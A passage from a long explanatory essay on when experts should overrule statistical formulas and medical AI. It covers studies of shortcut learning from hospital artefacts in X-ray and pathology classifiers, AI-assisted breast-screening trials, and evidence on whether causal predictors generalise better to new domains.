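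These results weaken the case for trusting expert judgment on the grounds that it rests on understanding, but they don't show that the understanding was false. Clinicians could have been right about what causes relapse and still have weighted symptoms inconsistently from one patient to the next, which a formula does not do. The experts also did about as well as the formulas in nearly half of the studies, but the formulas were rarely much worse and cost less.

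### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which an expert should overrule the formula. A formula based on age, occupation and personality gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who then learns that the professor has just broken a leg should abandon that estimate.

The broken leg is a good reason to overrule the formula. It is easy to verify, and people who disagree about the professor's tastes will agree about the plaster cast. It is also rare, so the formula's data probably include too few broken legs for the formula to account for them. And the link from a broken leg to a night at home is short and almost certain. The person who overrules the formula needs causal understanding, because there may be no record of how often professors with broken legs go to the cinema. In the weighing formula, the broken leg makes the expert's accuracy on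 the case higher than the predictor's.

Most facts that tempt experts to override a formula are weaker evidence than a broken leg. A psychologist may feel that a parolee's new girlfriend will keep him out of trouble, but the formula's data probably include many parolees with new girlfriends, some of whom went back to prison. Meehl worried that clinicians would treat too many facts like broken legs. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed studies in which clinicians saw the formula's answer and could depart from it. The clinicians generally did worse than they would have by always following it.

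Overruling yes-or-no predictions improves accuracy only if more than half of the exceptions are right. Workplace data suggest that many experts are right less often than that. *Discretion in Hiring* (Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for applicants. Managers could hire against the test's recommendations, and managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner.

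*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, examines judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail advice. When they did, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random, but the other 10% did better. Some experts evidently recognise real exceptions, so a hospital would learn more from scoring each radiologist's overrides than from an average for the profession.

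### Overruling an AI

Medical AI has a better record than the formulas Meehl studied, and it can use a whole image, which leaves fewer facts for an expert to add. In Damar and Yaman's study, the emergency physician cleared some patients whom the system flagged, and was right in about a third of those cases. The physician worked without the system, however, and might have changed some of those readings after seeing its answers.

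*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection* (Nora Eisemann, Stefan Bunk and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study, in which doctors saw the AI's answers. It followed 463,094 women who had breast screening in Germany, and radiologists used an AI system for 260,739 of them. The system marked some scans as normal and raised an alert if a radiologist was about to clear a scan it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the system and 5.7 without it. They chose when to use it, so part of the difference may have other causes.

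The system raised its alert for 3,959 women. Radiologists changed their minds about 1,077 of them, and 204 of these turned out to have cancer. In those cases, following the AI clearly helped. The other 2,882 alerts, which the radiologists rejected, are harder to judge. Cancer is rare in screening, so most of the rejections were probably right, even if the AI is the better reader overall. But a woman whose alert is rejected normally has no further tests, so a cancer may not be found until much later. A hospital that wants to measure how often its doctors are right to overrule the AI has to follow these patients up.

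Disagreement in the other direction was much less productive. The AI marked as normal 8,032 scans that radiologists sent to a panel for discussion. The panel called back 1,905 of the women, and 20 of them (about 1%) had cancer, compared with about 18% of all women called back in the AI group. The radiologists' suspicions were nearly always wrong as predictions, but they led to the discovery of 20 cancers, which may justify the extra tests.

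Doctors can also trust an AI too much. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI. All could consult advice from ChatGPT, but for half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73%, and the others scored 85%. Doctors could in principle have caught the planted errors from medical knowledge, so having causal understanding did not guarantee that they used it. The experiment does not show how doctors fare with errors an AI makes on its own, which are probably rarer and may be harder to spot.

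*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, using AI systems that are now out of date, and found that people working with an AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to rely on help.

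*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to the radiologist's situation. Professional radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI's predictions did not make them more accurate on average. They gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent although both came from the same image. Their accuracy improved when they saw the clinical history, which the AI did not have.

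## How an accurate medical classifier can rest on hospital artefacts

Trials have exposed many mistakes in doctors' causal reasoning, but a test can also make a classifier look better than it is. X-rays and tissue slides carry traces of the hospital that made them, such as the style of a marker or the shade of a dye. If one hospital has far more sick patients than another, a classifier can score well partly by recognising the hospital.

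### Pneumonia X-rays from three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) knew of no earlier study that had tested whether neural networks for reading X-rays also work at hospitals that supplied none of their training data. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of X-rays labelled as showing pneumonia was far higher at Mount Sinai (34.2%) than at NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%).

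They trained one network on X-rays from NIH, one on X-rays from Mount Sinai and one on both. They then tested each network on X-rays from patients who were not in the training data. The table gives the AUCs.

| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
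| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

In three of Zech and colleagues' five comparisons between an internal and an external test, the network did significantly worse at the outside hospital. The network trained on data from both hospitals had the largest fall, from 0.931 to 0.815.

Training on data from both hospitals hardly improved that network's ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones within either hospital. Its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as for the networks trained on one hospital alone. Its AUC rose to 0.931 only when the test mixed patients from the two hospitals, because the test then included many pairs in which the sick patient was at Mount Sinai and the healthy one at NIH.

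The pooled score greatly overstates how useful the network would have been to a doctor at either hospital. Zech and colleagues set the threshold for flagging an X-ray separately for each test, so that the network caught 95% of the pneumonia cases. It then wrongly flagged 29% of the X-rays without pneumonia in the pooled test, 55% at Mount Sinai alone, and 77% at NIH alone.

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital from the X-ray. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai, or more than 99.9% of each. Technicians place a small metal token in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, and the tokens differ between hospitals, but the network could identify the hospital without them. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays divided into 49 regions each, an average of about 36 regions per X-ray were each sufficient to identify the hospital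 with at least 95% confidence.

### How well the hospital alone predicts pneumonia

A program could get a high score on the pooled test without looking at any lungs. Suppose it gives every Mount Sinai X-ray the same high score and every NIH X-ray the same low score. Its AUC depends on two shares:

- *p* is the share of all pneumonia cases that come from Mount Sinai.
- *q* is the share of all X-rays without pneumonia that come from NIH.

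Now pick a random X-ray with pneumonia and a random one without. The program ranks the pair correctly if the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, which has probability *pq*. If both come from the same hospital, their scores are tied, and a tie counts as half a correct answer. So

AUC = *pq* + ½[*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*] = (*p* + *q*) / 2.

Mount Sinai had 14,515 of the 15,868 X-rays with pneumonia, so *p* is 0.915. NIH had 110,767 of the 138,648 without it, so *q* is 0.799. Their average is 0.857. Zech and colleagues tried the same rule on their test set, which held about a fifth of the patients, and got 0.861, higher than any of their networks scored within a single hospital.

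### Varying only the prevalence

These figures suggest that the network used the hospital as a clue, but the hospitals differed in other ways too. Zech and colleagues therefore built five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals, and trained a new network on each set. The third column below applies the formula above to each set, and the last two columns give the networks' AUCs.

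| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network, internal test | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the internal test. In the other four sets, its internal score was higher and its Indiana score was lower. The five networks' ranking on the internal test was the reverse of their ranking in Indiana, so a developer who chose the one with the best internal score would have chosen the worst one for Indiana. The exact order may be partly due to chance, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and each AUC there is uncertain by about 0.09. But the gap between the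 internal and external scores was statistically significant in all four unbalanced sets.

Even a classifier trained at a single hospital can rely on artefacts. A network could tell Mount Sinai's ward patients from its emergency patients in all 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, compared with 32.8%). Zech and colleagues found out why the network could do this only after looking through the images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency X-rays with inverted colours.

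### COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 from a chest X-ray with high accuracy. Many had taken their COVID-19 images from one source and their other images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated this set-up by combining 408 COVID-19 X-rays, mostly taken from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 X-rays from NIH. A network trained on them did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. A network trained on the Spanish X-rays also did much worse when tested on the first set. This surprised DeGrave and colleagues, because the Spanish images all came from one region. However, the images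 without COVID-19 came from a single hospital, while the COVID-19 images came from several hospitals and a later period.

A network can also do worse at a new hospital because the task there is harder. Authors may choose striking X-rays for their papers, whereas the Spanish patients counted as positive if a laboratory test found the virus, even if their lungs looked normal. To check this, DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. The performance gap remained, and it also remained with simpler networks.

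DeGrave and colleagues then altered the images. When they swapped the left-right markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 for the healthy patient rose about a million-fold. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. In another healthy patient's X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top edge raised the odds about 700-fold, because patients in the COVID-19 images tended to be positioned that way. The researchers found some evidence that the networks also used real signs of disease in the lungs, but concluded that these signs accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

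More careful data collection can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether a network could identify COVID-19 cases from an image's sharpness or contrast alone. It could in COVIDx, a popular public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The test covered only these two kinds of shortcut, so the three collections may contain others.

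### Tissue slides from 34 medical centres

The X-ray networks are old for AI systems, and each learned from only a few sources. Newer evidence comes from pathology, where doctors diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a huge number of tissue images. It converts each small patch of a slide into a long list of numbers, and patches that share features the model detects get similar lists. A developer can then train a simple classifier on these lists to make a particular diagnosis.

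de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, wanted to know whether patches with similar lists come from similar tissue or from the same hospital. They took 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres, and found the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch, meaning the patches with the most similar lists. Their robustness index is

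R = (number of neighbours with the same cancer type) / (number of neighbours from the same centre),

with both numbers added up over all patches. If an average patch has 30 neighbours of its own cancer type and 40 from its own centre, the index is 0.75. (A neighbour can count towards both.) On these data, the index could range from about 0.25, for a model that captured only the centre, to 4, for one that captured only the cancer type. Of the ten foundation models they tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

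Accuracy on cancer type did not reveal the problem. A simple classifier built on Phikon-v2 was the best at identifying both the cancer type, with 83% accuracy, and the medical centre, with 99.3%.

de Jong and colleagues also examined the mistakes. When a patch's neighbours led to the wrong cancer type, they checked where the misleading neighbours came from. If the centre made no difference, about one in five would have come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did. The classifier was mistaking one cancer for another because the same laboratory had prepared both slides.

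Several of the same researchers later helped build PathoROB, a larger public benchmark. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) used it to test 20 foundation models on 28 classes of tissue from 34 medical centres. *Nature Communications* published the study in June 2026. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that led the work, reports that simple classifiers could identify which medical centre a patch came from with 88–98% accuracy, using the lists of numbers the models produced. In one example, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital whose slides the classifier had learned to associate with healthy tissue.

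PathoROB's version of the robustness index has a maximum of 1. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer, reports that PathoROB's scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, so no model was fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.692). According to BIFOLD, the best results came from large models trained on varied data and from models that learned from written reports as well as images. Virchow2's lists, for instance, separated tumours from normal tissue first and hospitals second, while Phikon-v2's did the reverse.

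### Correcting for known shortcuts

Developers can weaken a shortcut by changing the training data. Müller and Berens trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs on X-rays in which the patient's sex predicted the diagnosis 95% of the time. Its AUC was 0.79 on the ordinary test set but fell to 0.46, worse than guessing, when they reversed the link between sex and diagnosis. They then trained a network using the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis more often, and its AUC was 0.84 on the reversed test and 0.88 on the ordinary one. This method requires a record of each patient's sex and at least a few examples of every combination. DeGrave and colleagues' first data set had no healthy patients from the COVID-19 source, so rebalancing could not have fixed it.

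Another approach is to retrain the foundation model. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) retrained ten models and raised their average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 rose from 0.47 to 0.81. On a test set from five Dutch centres, its lists had grouped patches by centre. After retraining, they grouped them by whether the tissue contained cancer, though none of the five centres had contributed to the retraining. The models also generally did better on other pathology tasks. Filiot and colleagues work for Waiv, a company that develops such models, but *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports similar results. Every model improved, and their scores converged on about 0.9.

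A hospital can also leave the foundation model unchanged and correct its output. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, Zhang (2026) added a small network that removes information about the hospital, and the classifier recognised disease at least as well as before. Kömen and colleagues found that similar corrections greatly reduced the risk of errors due to the hospital but did not eliminate it. Newer methods have raised the index further, but a better index does not guarantee correct diagnoses at a new hospital, because the index measures only which patches resemble each other.

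### Is a hospital's prevalence legitimate evidence?

The pneumonia network can be right to use the hospital as a clue, as long as it is applied only at Mount Sinai and NIH and their patients don't change. About 34% of X-rays at Mount Sinai show pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH, and an estimate of a patient's risk should start from the hospital's rate. Suppose a faint shadow makes the odds of pneumonia ten times as high. The probability then rises from 34% to 84% at Mount Sinai, but from 1.2% to only 11% at NIH, so the network should score the same shadow higher at Mount Sinai.

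The objection is correct, and it is the reason to define a shortcut by the conditions in which the classifier is meant to be used. The same feature can be sound evidence in one hospital and a shortcut in another. Kina and Petersen (2026) explain shortcuts similarly in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*. Ordinary training leads a classifier to match its scores to the prevalence of disease in each group of patients it can recognise, and the scores become misleading once those prevalences no longer apply.

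Even so, the pooled score exaggerates what the network can contribute. A doctor at Mount Sinai already knows which hospital the patient is in and needs information about the patient's lungs. The scores within each hospital (0.805 and 0.733) are a better measure of how well the network provides that. A doctor who does not know that the network's prediction already reflects the hospital's high prevalence may also count that prevalence twice.

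The 34.2% figure is doubtful. Many of the Mount Sinai X-rays were bedside scans of patients too ill to go to the radiology department, which would explain a high rate of pneumonia. But Zech and colleagues used software to label the Mount Sinai images from radiologists' reports, and it counted an X-ray as positive if the report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. So the network may have partly learned how radiologists at Mount Sinai write their reports.

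Evidence can also be sound but come too late to be useful. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a drain into the chest. The drain shows up on X-rays, so a network can learn to detect it instead of the collapse. Kina and Petersen trained a network on X-rays in which 75% of patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 25% of the other patients. On test cases that fitted this pattern, its AUC was 0.995. On cases that went against it, such as untreated pneumothorax patients, its AUC was 0.23, so it usually rated patients without a pneumothorax as more likely to have one than patients who did. The high score is of little use to a doctor, because whoever inserted the drain already knew about the collapsed lung.

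Kina and Petersen then adjusted the network's scores as if the disease were equally common in patients with and without drains. The AUC became 0.73 on both kinds of case. So the network had also learned something about collapsed lungs, but its response to the drain had hidden this. The adjustment requires knowing whether each patient has a drain. It also reduces accuracy on cases that fit the pattern, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would keep the less useful, unadjusted version, as with the asthma correction described earlier.

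A radiologist who sees no white patch therefore has good reason to ask how well the classifier separates sick from healthy patients within the same hospital, department and type of scanner. If it separates them poorly, its label mostly reflects how common pneumonia is there. The radiologist can account for that rate without the classifier, and the missing patch is then a strong reason to doubt the label.

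### What external tests catch and miss

An external test is a good way to detect a shortcut that works only at the training hospitals. For example, the pneumonia network could not improve its accuracy on the Indiana X-rays by using the difference between Mount Sinai and NIH.

But an external test can't detect a shortcut that works everywhere. Hospitals all over the world treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a network that relies on drains could pass a test in any of them and still miss untreated patients. Zech and colleagues point out that portable scanners could be a similar shortcut for pneumonia. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the chest from front or back, even in images from hospitals outside their training data. If either is linked to COVID-19 at both the training and test hospitals, a network that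 relies on it will still score well. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warn that shortcuts may partly explain even the performance that remained in their external tests.

The outside hospital may also be too similar to the one where the classifier was trained. Three of the five Dutch centres in Filiot and colleagues' test set used the same model of slide scanner, and Phikon-v2 originally grouped their images together. Testing a classifier trained at one of these three centres on images from another would provide little evidence of how well it would work with a new scanner.

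A poor external result can have causes other than a shortcut. The new hospital may have milder cases or define the disease differently, or the result may be due to chance if the hospital has as few cases as Indiana. Zech and colleagues note that a network could even do better at an outside hospital, for example if that hospital had labelled its images more carefully. DeGrave and colleagues made a stronger case for shortcuts because they ruled out other explanations and altered the images.

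A hospital can learn more about a particular risk by varying one thing at a time. For example, a laboratory can stain or scan the same tissue in several ways and see whether the model's diagnosis changes. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven AI models this way on soft tissue tumours. It found that some foundation models were fairly robust to these changes, especially after training that included a few slides with different stains. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, which concerns the standard pink and purple tissue dyes, found that a model's robustness was only partly related to its accuracy, so a hospital has to test for robustness separately. Researchers can also look inside a network for signs of what it relies on.

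### Trials in breast screening

Zech et al. and DeGrave et al. built their networks to study the problem, not to diagnose patients. PathoROB mainly tests general-purpose models that developers would still have to adapt. Some imaging systems have since done well in large trials with patients.

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the usual procedure, two radiologists read every scan. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that in the AI group, a commercial system rated each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10.

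The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result but before the next screening is due. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That is roughly 82 women compared with 93, a difference that could be due to chance. But *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* describes a non-inferiority trial, which aimed to show that screening with AI was not appreciably worse, and the trial succeeded.

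Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists in the AI group also found 29% more cancers at screening and had 44% less reading to do. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the rate of false positives was no higher, which matters because a system can find more cancers by raising more alarms.

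A hospital signature could not explain these results. The women were assigned at random, so both groups should have had about the same mix of clinics, scanners and risks. It is also hard for a bad system to do well on interval cancers, because many of them are found through symptoms, whatever score the AI gave. If the system had been recognising clinics instead of tumours, many women with cancer would have received low scores and only a single reading, and some of those cancers would probably have been found later.

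Still, a radiologist read every scan, so MASAI tested radiologists working with an AI, not the AI alone. So did the larger German screening study described earlier, which was not randomised. Both studies took place in organised national programmes, and neither can rule out a drop in accuracy after a change of scanner or in another country.

England is now running a larger trial, called EDITH. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment had begun by early December 2026.

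## Whether causal models hold up better when conditions change

When researchers tested predictors on real data, those that used only causes did worse in new places than those that used everything available, even though statisticians have proved a theorem that predictors built on causes should do better there. The case for using causes is that they stay much the same from place to place. Pneumonia, for example, develops in much the same way everywhere, whereas an X-ray classifier that has learned to recognise one hospital is of little use at another.

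### A guarantee about the worst case

Suppose X causes Y, and Y causes Z. X could be the dose of a toxin, Y the resulting liver damage, and Z a blood test result that rises with the damage. Let Y = X + e and Z = Y + u, where e and u are unrelated random noise with variances of 1 and 0.25. The task is to predict Y, and the error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual values.

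The best prediction from the cause alone is that Y equals X, and its error is 1. The blood test tracks the damage more closely than the dose does, so the best prediction from both, 0.2X + 0.8Z, gives the test four times the weight of the dose and has an error of 0.2.

Suppose a hospital keeps using this formula after switching to a cruder blood test, which changes the variance of u to v. The formula is off by 0.2e − 0.8u for each patient, so its error is 0.04 + 0.64v. The predictor that uses only X still has an error of 1, because it doesn't use the test. Its error is lower than the formula's once v is above 1.5, or six times the old variance. If the variance had only grown fivefold, dropping the test would have made the predictions worse.

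Only the causal predictor's error has a limit whatever happens to X and Z. If a formula gives Z any weight, its error can be arbitrarily large when the test goes badly enough wrong. The same is true of a formula that multiplies X by anything other than 1 when the doses become large enough.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out the general theorem. An intervention here means any change, deliberate or not, that sets variables other than Y to new values. For each predictor, find the intervention that makes its average error largest. The predictor that uses the true relation between Y and its causes has the smallest worst-case error. In symbols, for every other predictor f,

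max over Q of E_Q[error of causal predictor] ≤ max over Q of E_Q[error of f],

where Q stands for the conditions that an intervention produces and E_Q for the average under those conditions.

The theorem assumes that the predictor includes all the direct causes of Y, and that the way they produce Y, including the noise, stays the same. It also allows interventions of any size. If v could never go above 1.5 in the example, and nothing else changed, the formula with the blood test would be at least as good as the causal predictor even in the worst case. The theorem's guarantee also covers only the worst case, and in the conditions a hospital actually encounters, the causal predictor may have five times the error of the formula with the blood test.

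### The Lucas critique

Economists came to a similar idea by thinking about government policy. In 1944 Trygve Haavelmo compared an economic regularity to the relation between a car's throttle and its speed on a flat, dry road. A driver can measure that relation without knowing how the engine works, and can rely on it until the car or the road changes.

In 1976 Robert Lucas criticized the forecasting models that governments were using. In past data, unemployment had tended to be lower when inflation was higher, and some economists concluded that a government could create jobs by accepting more inflation. Lucas argued that this relation depended on what firms and workers expected. Once a government raised inflation on purpose, people would come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, and the extra jobs would disappear. A model could therefore predict well for years under the old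 policy and still be wrong about the effects of a new one. Lucas proposed building models from things that a policy would not change, such as people's preferences and the technology firms use.

The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk had the same problem, because the pattern it learned depended on the hospitals' policy of sending those patients to intensive care. But the Lucas critique, like the theorem, helps only someone who is right about what will stay the same. An economist who wrongly treats preferences as fixed may do no better than one who fits a curve to old data.

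### A test on 16 tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested whether the promised advantage of causal models shows up in ordinary data, using 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each data set covers several domains, such as regions, schools or groups of patients, so researchers can train a model in some domains and test it in another. In one task, they trained models to predict people's income level in the United States outside New England, then tested the models in New England. In another, they trained models to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, then tested them on patients with a different kind of insurance.

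To find the causal features, Nastl and Hardt read the research on each subject and asked a doctor for advice. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. A broader group, the "arguably causal" features, adds those that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them. For diabetes, where the domains were people of different races, they sorted the 25 features as follows:

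| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Sex, education, marital status, past smoking |
| Arguably causal | 17, including those 4 | Obesity, diet, exercise, alcohol, current smoking |
| Effects of diabetes | 6 | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, stroke |

Obesity is not in the first group because insulin treatment can also make people gain weight.

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison. Some were boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Others were neural networks, and some used methods designed to cope with distribution shift. The researchers chose the best version of each type using only data from the old domains, as a developer would have to.

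In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature were the most accurate in both the old and the new domains, allowing for the margins of error. Models that used only arguably causal features came next, and those that used only strictly causal features came last. In seven tasks, the models that used every feature also lost significantly less accuracy in the new domain than the causal models did. The causal models lost less in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, because they predicted the same outcome for everyone.

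Five of the tasks included features that were clearly effects of the outcome. These features were poor predictors on their own, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. But adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain for all five tasks.

A mistake in classifying one feature is unlikely to explain these results. Nastl and Hardt removed the causal features one at a time, and also tried 500 random sets of features for each task. Almost none of these sets beat the full set in a new domain. The exception was a task predicting whether pupils would solve a problem in an online learning tool, where leaving out the skill being tested improved accuracy at new schools. But the skill a problem requires surely affects whether pupils solve it, so this exception is not evidence for causal models either.

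### Why the result does not refute the theorem

Nastl and Hardt accept the theorem but doubt that its assumptions hold in data like theirs. The theorem covers interventions of any size, while the differences between real regions or groups of patients may be mild. In their simulations, causal features became the best choice only after a strong shift. They also suggest why ordinary models did so well. If a new domain contains the same kinds of people in different proportions, the best prediction for each kind of person may be unchanged, so a model that was close to the best in the old domain will stay close to the best in the new one.

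The lists of causes were also far from complete. For deaths in hospital, Nastl and Hardt counted only five of 7,491 features as causal, including age, sex and ethnicity. The five left out blood pressure and oxygen levels, which any doctor would check when predicting who will die in intensive care. In seven of the 16 tasks, models limited to causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

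The arguably causal features are closer to what an expert would use, and they did much better. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, reran part of the comparison. With boosted trees, the average accuracies were:

| | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old domains | 81.2% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| New domains | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |

Adding the plausible causes closes nearly all of the seven-point gap in new domains. Three of the five methods that Reddy and colleagues tried, including an ordinary neural network, were slightly more accurate in new domains with the plausible causes than with the full set of features. The margins were about a point or less, and each method ran with a few random settings instead of its best ones, so these results don't show that causes are better. But the evidence is much stronger against using only the causes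 people are sure of than against using all the plausible ones.

### Missing causes

Reddy and colleagues think missing causes also explain why other features help. If a missing cause differs between domains, the relation between the recorded causes and the outcome will differ too, and other features may then carry information about the missing cause. For example, each American state has its own rules on who can receive food stamps, but a data set of households may not record those rules.

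In the liver example, suppose patients at a new hospital have been taking an unrecorded drug that adds 2 units of liver damage to each of them. The predictor that uses only the toxin dose does not account for this damage, so its error rises from 1 to 5. The formula 0.2X + 0.8Z has an error of only 0.36, because the extra damage shows up in the blood test. Predicting damage from one of its effects, such as the blood test result, therefore protects against changes in how the damage arises, but it is risky if a change alters how the damage affects the test.

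Reddy and colleagues looked for signs of missing causes in eight data sets and found that, in all of them, the relation between the features and the outcome differed from one domain to another. Missing causes would produce this pattern, but so would a real difference in how the recorded causes work. Social scientists often expect such differences. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller school classes, which may have improved results in Tennessee but did much less to improve them in California. If a cause works differently in a new place, a model that includes every cause may still predict poorly there.

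### Stable and unstable symptoms

A person who knows how a disease produces its symptoms can sometimes say which symptoms will still be informative elsewhere. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, illustrate this with two causes and two symptoms of skin cancer. One of the symptoms looks different in a population with another skin tone, and the other does not. All the noise variances are 1, and *t* is the change in the average of the unstable symptom. Their formulas give these errors in the new population:

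| Features used | *t* = 0 | *t* = 1 | *t* = 2 | *t* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Causes and the stable symptom | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Everything | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

Using everything is best until *t* reaches about 1.2, which fits what Nastl and Hardt found in their data. Beyond that, the causes plus the stable symptom are best. Using only the causes is never best. Choosing correctly after a large shift requires knowing which symptom will change, and a list of causes does not include that.

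A hospital that lacks this knowledge can partly make up for it with a few cases from the new population. Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed to pick the better of two models is roughly inversely proportional to the difference between their errors, beyond a minimum that grows with the number of features. At *t* = 3, using every feature gives an error 0.83 higher than using only the causes and the stable symptom, so the hospital would need relatively few patients to detect the problem. At *t* = 1.5, the difference is only 0.08, so it would need about ten times as many, but a wrong choice would also do much less harm.

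### Algorithms that look for invariant causes

Often nobody knows all the causes, so researchers have designed algorithms to find them by comparing domains. If a feature is only a shortcut, its relation to the outcome should vary between domains. Invariant causal prediction, for example, finds every set of features whose relation to the outcome is the same in all the training domains, and keeps only the features that appear in every such set. Invariant risk minimisation trains a model to summarise its inputs so that the same prediction rule works best in every training domain.

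Nastl and Hardt tested five methods based on invariance on the eight tasks that had enough training domains. None did better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction found a cause in only one of the six tasks for which they report its results. Another algorithm for finding causes selected the number of weeks a person worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is more plausibly an effect.

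Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, attribute the gap between theory and practice to the small number of training domains. The theoretical guarantees for domain generalization methods usually require many domains or very varied ones. With only a few domains, nobody can check whether a relation that held in all of them will hold in the next. The methods may also discard useful information about the true causes while trying to remove shortcuts.

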